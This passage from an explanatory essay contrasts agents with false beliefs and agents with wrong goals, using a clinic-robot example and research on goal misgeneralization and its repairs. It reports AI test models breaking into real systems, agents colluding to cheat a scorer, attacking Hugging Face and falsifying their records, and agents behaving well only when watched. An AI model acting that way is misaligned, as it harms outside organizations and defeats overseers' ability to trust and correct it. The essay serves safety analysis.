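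The readings help more when they arrive earlier. If they arrive after 500 trips and 100 interruptions, the misreading robot's interruptions stay at 100 while the other robot's reach 200. If the first interruption ruins a sterile operation, the readings arrive too late to prevent the worst of the damage, whichever robot caused it.

The readings also help only if the robot can use them. If its network is fixed and has no input for them, the robot will keep misreading the cue for as long as it would keep a wrong goal.

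### Which improvements make things worse

The planning argument applies to both robots. Suppose engineers give each robot a better map that reveals a second shortcut on every trip, and the same share of rooms is in use. Each robot now enters 400 occupied rooms instead of 200. A better occupancy sensor would keep the misreading robot out of occupied rooms but make no difference to the one that avoids lit lamps. So greater capability can make a misreading more dangerous too, unless it corrects the false belief.

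Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned reward by chopping trees on a small grid, and found that it did more harm as it became more skilled. New trees grew faster when more were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, any improvement in its chopping raised its reward, so its experience was consistent with either goal, chopping sustainably or chopping as fast as possible. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost no reward for a long time.

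The agent was still learning, and it eventually stopped felling trees indiscriminately when only a few were left. In other runs, the researchers set the regrowth rate on bare ground to zero. The agent then drove the trees extinct, and nothing it learned afterwards could bring them back.

Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization. But an agent that aimed for high long-run reward and overestimated how fast trees grow back would also have cleared the grid. The experiment is good evidence that a more skilled agent can do more damage and that correction can come too late, but it doesn't show that the damage required a wrong goal.

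*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues of agents with badly specified goals. The more capable agents departed further from what their designers intended than the less capable ones did. The departure sometimes grew abruptly as capability increased, which would make it hard to anticipate from tests on weaker agents.

### Reasons to hide a violation

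The clearest difference between the two failures is whether the agent has a reason to hide what it does. Shah and colleagues compare two imaginary, very knowledgeable systems. One does its task as intended. The other has a different goal, but it behaves well throughout training and waits because it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly.

The misreading robot has no reason to hide its route, because it doesn't recognize that it is breaking the norm. If someone asks where it has been, it will report that it drove through room 12 and that the room was empty. The second claim is false, but the nurse can check it against the appointment book.

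A wrong goal doesn't by itself produce concealment either. To hide its goal, the robot that avoids lit lamps would have to understand that discovery leads to retraining or removal, and plan to avoid being discovered. Ngo and colleagues use the term *situational awareness* for an agent's skill at applying knowledge about itself and its circumstances. They argue that an agent with this skill could behave as intended most of the time and misbehave only where it expects nobody to notice. Penalties may teach it which kinds of misbehaviour go unnoticed.

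Simpler systems can develop similar behaviour without any such understanding. Ngo and colleagues cite digital organisms that evolved to recognize when researchers were evaluating them. The organisms stopped the unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resumed it afterwards. In the clinic, the robot that avoids reprimands is the most likely to develop this way, because it can avoid a reprimand by entering a room unseen just as well as by staying out.

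How dangerous a failure is depends on how competent the agent remains, whether the failure continues after correction, whether its harm grows with the agent's abilities, and whether the agent has an incentive to conceal what it does. An agent that misreads a cue can be as competent as one with a wrong goal, and the harm it does can also grow as it improves. A wrong goal is more likely to survive correction and to give the agent something to hide, so it is usually more dangerous over a long period, though the two may be equally dangerous during the first day in the new wing.

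### Whether anyone would deploy such an agent

Hadshar doubts that badly wrong goals would get past testing. She argues that in real settings, a system with a wrong goal is often visibly incompetent too. The classifier that associated rulers with malignant tumours, for example, would do badly on a more varied set of photographs. Developers would notice, so systems with very wrong goals are "unlikely to be deployed". At the time of her review, she had found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization, and every example she knew of came from a demonstration.

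This objection has force when the shift is common. If the clinic had tried its robot in the new wing for one day with somebody watching, it would have seen the interruptions and withdrawn the robot. The same trial would have caught a robot that misread the lamps, so such trials make both failures less dangerous but don't change which is worse.

That argument is much weaker when the shift is rare. Suppose the lamps in the old wing fail on one day in 1,000. A trial of 100 days has only about a 10% chance of including such a day (1 − 0.999^100), while ten years of use have about a 97% chance. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, stay fixed throughout training, and that developers can't anticipate every one that might change. They suggest that when many powerful systems are in use, one such change could make a few of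 them fail, and those failures could create unfamiliar conditions for others.

A shift may do little total harm because it is rare. The reply to Hadshar is strongest when a single failure is severe, or when many copies of the same agent meet the shift at once. It is also stronger for an agent that recognizes tests, since a longer trial won't reveal behaviour that the agent saves for later.

The objection also assumes that a system does its harm after deployment. In 2026, agents from two AI companies broke into other organizations' computer systems while the companies were still testing the agents.

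### Real systems mistaken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of the company's Claude models. In six of them, a model gained unauthorized access to real systems, affecting three organizations. Each model had to find information hidden on another computer in a fictional scenario. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that provided the test environment.

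An internal research model treated the real systems as part of the exercise for most of its run. When it worked out that its target had no connection to the exercise, it concluded that the target was real and stopped without being told to. The misreading clinic robot would also stop if it learned that a room was in use. A false belief is therefore a good explanation for the model's earlier actions, although Anthropic says it still went further than it should have.

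The model Mythos 5 is a harder case. Early in its run, it noted that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, and called that "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026, and never reconsidered. Its attack reached 15 real systems.

The model's belief was false, so this looks like a misreading. But the model had poor reasons for the belief, and holding it allowed the model to continue with its task. An agent that concludes "this is only a simulation" whenever a norm gets in the way will break the norm about as often as one that gives the norm little weight. One run can't show whether the task influenced the conclusion. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same evidence and asking whether the environment is real when it has nothing to gain from either answer.

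Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued each time. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. That is a mistake about what the exercise permitted, much like that of a robot with the wrong rule. Anthropic says more generally that models which recognized a real system and continued did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its account of Opus 4.7's runs mentions this reasoning in only those two. In the other two, the model may have made the same assumption, or it may have known that the target was out of bounds and continued anyway.

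Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Based on the published details, that view is reasonable for the research model and less certain for the other two. An agent can do this kind of harm without a goal of its own, just by giving too much weight to its assigned task. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and it cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

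### Agents that knew the attack was out of bounds

In the other case, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages and began working together to cheat the program that scored their tasks. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

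METR reports that these agents realized the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

A false belief still played a role. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers to their tasks without solving them. They believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, but as far as METR understands, OpenAI hadn't implemented that check. If the agents had known this, they would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face. They would probably still have cheated by submitting the answers, so better information might have prevented the most serious harm without making the agents any more willing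 to follow the rules.

METR's findings rule out a simple misreading of the target, but they fit more than one of the remaining explanations. The agents may have given some weight to the norm but more to a passing score, which would be outbidding. Or they may have learned to pursue passing scores instead of honest solutions. If their training had rewarded successful cheating, the reward would be partly at fault. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't tell from its findings which explanation is right.

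The evidence of concealment is clearer. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample of about 1,300 transcripts expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified output. The falsifications METR found were small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about tampering was always about deceiving the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

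That is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a falsified record misleads anyone who reads it, including human investigators. METR also had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. One of these was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges it may have missed more sophisticated tampering. The investigators had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't test whether it would have left Hugging Face alone if someone had told it the truth about the scorer.

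## How the repair depends on the cause

Telling an agent the truth prevents a violation only if a false belief was causing it. To get its robot back to work in the new wing, the clinic could give it better information about the rooms, state the rule, retrain it or raise the norm weight. But each repair would leave at least one version of the robot interrupting as many appointments as before.

Suppose again that the robot has 1,000 trips to make, each with a shortcut worth 1 through a room with a dark lamp, and that 200 of these rooms are in use. Four different robots would all take every shortcut. Robot A puts the probability that a dark room is in use at 0.02. Robot B avoids only lit lamps. Robot C hears the patients but thinks the clinic's rule is about lamps. These three give themselves a penalty of 10 for whatever they treat as a violation. Robot D knows the rule and which rooms are in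 use, but its penalty is only 0.5, which is less than the shortcut is worth. The table shows how many appointments each robot would interrupt if the repair worked as well as it could.

| Repair | Misreads dark lamps (robot A) | Thinks the rule is about lamps | Avoids lit lamps (robot B) | Gives the norm too little weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Accurate readings of which rooms are in use | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
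| A statement of the rule | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Retraining where lamps and occupancy disagree | 0, but it needs another sensor to keep using shortcuts | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Ten times the norm weight | 0, but it stops using shortcuts | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Raising the norm weight far enough would look like a successful repair of robot A to an engineer who counted only interruptions. At a weight of 40, the shortcut is still worth taking (1 − 40 × 0.02 = 0.2). At 100, the total is −1, so the robot stays out of every room. It avoids the 200 interruptions but also gives up 800 harmless shortcuts. No weight would make it treat the two groups of rooms differently, because its estimate is 0.02 for all of them.

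Similarly, when Li and colleagues added penalties in *NormGym*, the reinforcement learners spent over half their steps waiting, and full successes without a violation hardly increased.

### Better information about the room

Robot A already assigns the right penalty to entering a room in use, so its route will improve as soon as it gets better at estimating which rooms are in use. The clinic could connect the lamps, add an occupancy sensor or give the robot the appointment calendar. The best evidence for this kind of repair is the *NormAct* experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro complied much more often when it was given descriptions of the relevant facts. Some of those descriptions also included guidance.

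Installing a microphone doesn't ensure that a trained network will use it, since the robot may learn little about voices while the lamps always show correctly whether a room is occupied. Engineers would have to retrain the network with some lamps that are misleading. Alternatively, they could build the occupancy estimate as a separate component and replace only that.

Better sensing does not help robot B. It could make the robot that avoids reprimands behave worse, because if that robot can tell when the nurse is away, it can enter more rooms without a reprimand.

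### Contrasting cases and usable sanctions

If the robot is wrong about the rule and someone at the clinic can state it, the simplest repair is to tell the robot. Many norms are unwritten, however, and then the robot has to learn from cases in which the candidate rules require different actions.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.9 to "keep out when the lamp is lit" and 0.1 to "keep out of rooms in use". In the old wing, both rules predict the same reprimands, so even a thousand of them would not change these probabilities. Now the robot enters an occupied room where the lamp is off, and the nurse reprimands it. If she reprimands 90% of violations and 1% of permitted entries, this one reprimand raises the probability of the correct rule from 0.1 to 0.91 (0.09 / 0.099).

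The robot also has to know what the reprimand was for. The refusals in the discussion experiment by Wynn and colleagues didn't make that clear. One of the normative modules compares messages the community accepted with those it refused, to find the feature that led to the refusal. This only works if the messages differ in few enough ways. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should test whether the community would still have sanctioned a response if it had lacked a particular feature. In the clinic, the nurse could help by objecting as soon as the robot goes through the door, and by letting it enter an empty room under a lit lamp without comment.

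Penalizing mistakes more heavily is a poor substitute for such evidence, because a newcomer that can't tell the rule from a habit doesn't know which one to drop. When Wynn and colleagues imposed a word limit that penalized newcomers for copying habits, the newcomers' answers and their compliance both got worse.

Training a model to learn norms in general is harder still. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that takes both images and text, on 33 of their norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained separate copies for each of the four kinds of norm, using four exercises: picking the norm in force from a list, choosing a permitted and efficient move, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and both choosing and judging moves.

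| Training | Accuracy on the exercise itself, before and after | Goals reached in the café | Full success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | 0% |
| Picking the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 43.1% | 2.0% |
| Judging a move | 53.4% → 79.9% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Choosing and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 44.1% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned the exercises, and it also improved on norms it hadn't trained on, but little of the improvement carried over to the café, where it had to work out a norm while pursuing its own goals. With three test episodes for each of 17 norms, the best result was about 7 successes in 51.

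Combining the exercises seems to have helped. The model trained only to choose moves reached almost as many goals as the one trained on both exercises, but it succeeded without a violation in only about one in 51 episodes. The fine-tuned models' beliefs about the norm still hardly changed after they saw other agents comply or receive sanctions, so the training seems to have improved how they acted more than how they learned. A larger model might do better, but Li and colleagues didn't try one.

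### Training where the proxy fails

Robot B needs to train in situations where avoiding lit lamps is no longer a good way to earn reward. In CoinRun, when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it in the test levels, and doing so in more levels helped further. The levels had always varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, but the agents had no reason to look for the coin as long as it stayed at the far right.

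A maze experiment was less encouraging. The agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

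A likely reason for the difference is how severe the proxy's failures were. An agent that heads for the corner will still end up near the cheese if it is only a few squares from the corner. A randomly placed coin can be anywhere in the level, so an agent that runs to the end may miss it completely. If this is right, the clinic should train its robot with some lamps that are plainly wrong, because the robot would learn much less from lamps that come on a minute late.

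Shah and colleagues repaired their shield-collecting agent in a similar way, by lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps. The longer episodes included situations with no monsters left, and an agent trained on them behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes as long as those in the test. This change was easy to make once they knew that the absence of monsters was the problem.

Retraining may also leave part of the old goal in place, since Brown and Young's agents kept early preferences through a second stage of training. The clinic should therefore test the retrained robot under both lit and unlit lamps.

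### Searching for the situations that matter

Engineers may not know which situations would expose a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, studies a training method that searches for them. An agent's *regret* in a situation is the best expected reward any policy could get there minus the expected reward the agent gets. The method trains the agent against an adversary, a program that selects situations where the agent's regret is high, rather than training it to maximize average reward over a fixed mix of situations.

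Robot B shows why this could help. When its lamp matches the room, it does as well as possible, so its regret is 0. When the room is occupied but the lamp is dark, it scores −9. Staying out would have scored 0, so its regret is 9. If such rooms make up 1% of training and the lamps are otherwise right, its average regret is 0.09, and a training process that stops within 0.1 of the best average score would end without correcting this behavior. An adversary would keep sending the robot to occupied rooms with dark lamps until it learned to stay out.

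The researchers prove a version of both points, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They call a situation distinguishing if an agent could do as well as possible by the proxy but fall well short by the true goal. If the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than the training's margin of error, ordinary training may return an agent that pursues only the proxy. This shows that the failure is possible but not that it is likely. Minimax-regret training minimizes the agent's highest regret. If it gets within ε of that minimum, the agent falls at most ε short of the best expected reward, however often each situation occurs after deployment.

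The guarantee covers only situations that training could have included, and it assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing situations. If the clinic scored its robot with a norm model that relied on lamps, the robot would receive a full score for entering an occupied room with a dark lamp, and the adversary would find no regret there.

The simplest form of the guarantee also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant. Otherwise the bound has to allow for regret that no policy could avoid. A robot that senses only lamps can't tell whether a dark room is in use, so no amount of training can get its highest regret in dark rooms below 0.9. It reaches 0.9 by entering one in ten dark rooms at random, which gives the same regret whether the room is in use (0.1 × 9) or empty (0.9 × 1).

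The results depended on how well the adversary could find and recognize useful situations. The researchers built three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in a corner of the maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent spent keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarcer than chests. With ordinary training, agents learned the proxy until levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10% of training in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below that.

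The strongest method, which could edit levels as well as select them, worked at every share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. But it calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside a simple grid. A more realistic version estimated the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent had earned on that level. In the key world, this version did worse than ordinary training. An agent seldom earns a high reward by chance in a level with few chests, so the estimate was too low and the adversary overlooked the levels that mattered.

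### A higher weight or a prohibition

Engineers can repair the robot that gives the norm too little weight by raising that weight, without adding information or cases. In the earlier example, an urgent delivery was worth 30, the norm model scored entry at 0.9 and the norm weight was 20. Any weight above 33.3 keeps that robot out. At 40, entering yields 30 − 36 = −6, while a delivery to a room scored at 0.05 still yields 28. To choose the weight, engineers need to know the largest gain that a violation could bring. Li and colleagues could work this out for *NormGym*, but a clinic may not know how urgent its most urgent delivery will be.

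A hard constraint avoids that calculation by removing forbidden actions from the agent's options. Li and colleagues tested this with a route planner that was given the true norm and assigned every violation an infinite penalty. It reached all its goals without violations, both in the café and in the new layouts.

That planner never had to learn the norm. When the norm model is learned, the constraint is only as good as the model's judgement. The text-adventure agents' remaining misconduct, for example, came mostly from their judge's mistakes. If the clinic forbade entry to any room scored above 0.5, robot A would still enter occupied rooms with dark lamps, because a norm model that had the same estimate as the robot would score those rooms at 0.02.

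A constraint also has no exceptions unless someone writes them in. If a patient collapses and the doctor needs equipment the robot is carrying, a robot with a finite norm weight might go in, while one with an absolute prohibition would wait in the corridor. The clinic may want the prohibition anyway, but should then decide in advance what counts as an emergency.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

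Another approach is to keep every hypothesis that fits the training record, without deciding beforehand which is right, and ask a person when they imply different actions. Shah and colleagues suggest doing this with several networks trained on the same data, or with a network that represents uncertainty about its own weights. For the clinic, the hypotheses could be "keep out of rooms in use" and "keep out when the lamp is lit". Under both, the robot may enter an empty room with a dark lamp, so it goes in. Only the second allows it to enter an occupied room with a dark lamp, so in that case it asks the nurse.

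The drawback is excessive caution, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the robot keeps 100 further hypotheses, each of which forbids an independently chosen random 1% of the permitted rooms. If it enters a room only when every hypothesis permits it, it will ask about roughly 63% of the rooms it could safely have entered (1 − 0.99^100). A nurse who gets that many questions may stop reading them carefully.

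The robot could instead average the hypotheses and ask only when the answer is uncertain enough, but its choice would then depend heavily on its initial probabilities. Training in the old wing can't correct those, because both of the clinic's hypotheses fit the record equally well. Suppose asking reduces the value by 0.2 and the robot uses the shortcut only if the nurse says the room is free. For robot A, entering a dark room without asking is worth 0.8 and asking is worth 0.78 (0.98 − 0.2), so it confidently acts on its mistake without asking the question that would have corrected it.

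The robot also needs networks that can disagree. If they all learned to rely on the lamps, they will agree that the dark rooms are free. Training them from different random seeds may not produce disagreement when one cue is much easier to learn than the others.

### Whether varied training makes diagnosis unnecessary

Retraining on cases where lamps and occupancy disagreed stopped three of the four robots in the table from interrupting. An engineer could reasonably conclude that she should vary the training and skip the diagnosis. If the robot then behaves well, it hardly matters whether she corrected a belief or a goal. The 2% result in CoinRun also suggests that the extra training needn't be extensive.

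This is a good argument when the engineer already knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues knew to move the coin because they had designed the experiment around it. Designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of variety before deployment, which Shah and colleagues consider a core difficulty. They point out that people often fail to do this even for image classifiers, whose task is much simpler than moving around a clinic.

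Minimax-regret training reduces this burden because designers don't have to identify the proxy, but they still have to build a simulator in which it can fail. When the initial mix contained no distinguishing levels, the level-editing method could still succeed, but only if its edits could create them. For example, if a clinic's simulator always makes each lamp match the state of its room, the adversary can't find a level where the two differ.

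Suppose the engineer retrains both robots in the old wing, with lamps lit over empty rooms and dark over occupied ones, while the nurse sits at her desk and reprimands them for every interruption. Robot B would learn to keep out of rooms in use. The robot that avoids reprimands would also behave perfectly, as it did before, and the engineer would send both back to the new wing. With nobody at the desk there, the second robot would start interrupting appointments again. If the engineer had run a short test with the nurse out of sight, he or she would have learned to vary the nurse's presence as well as the lamps.
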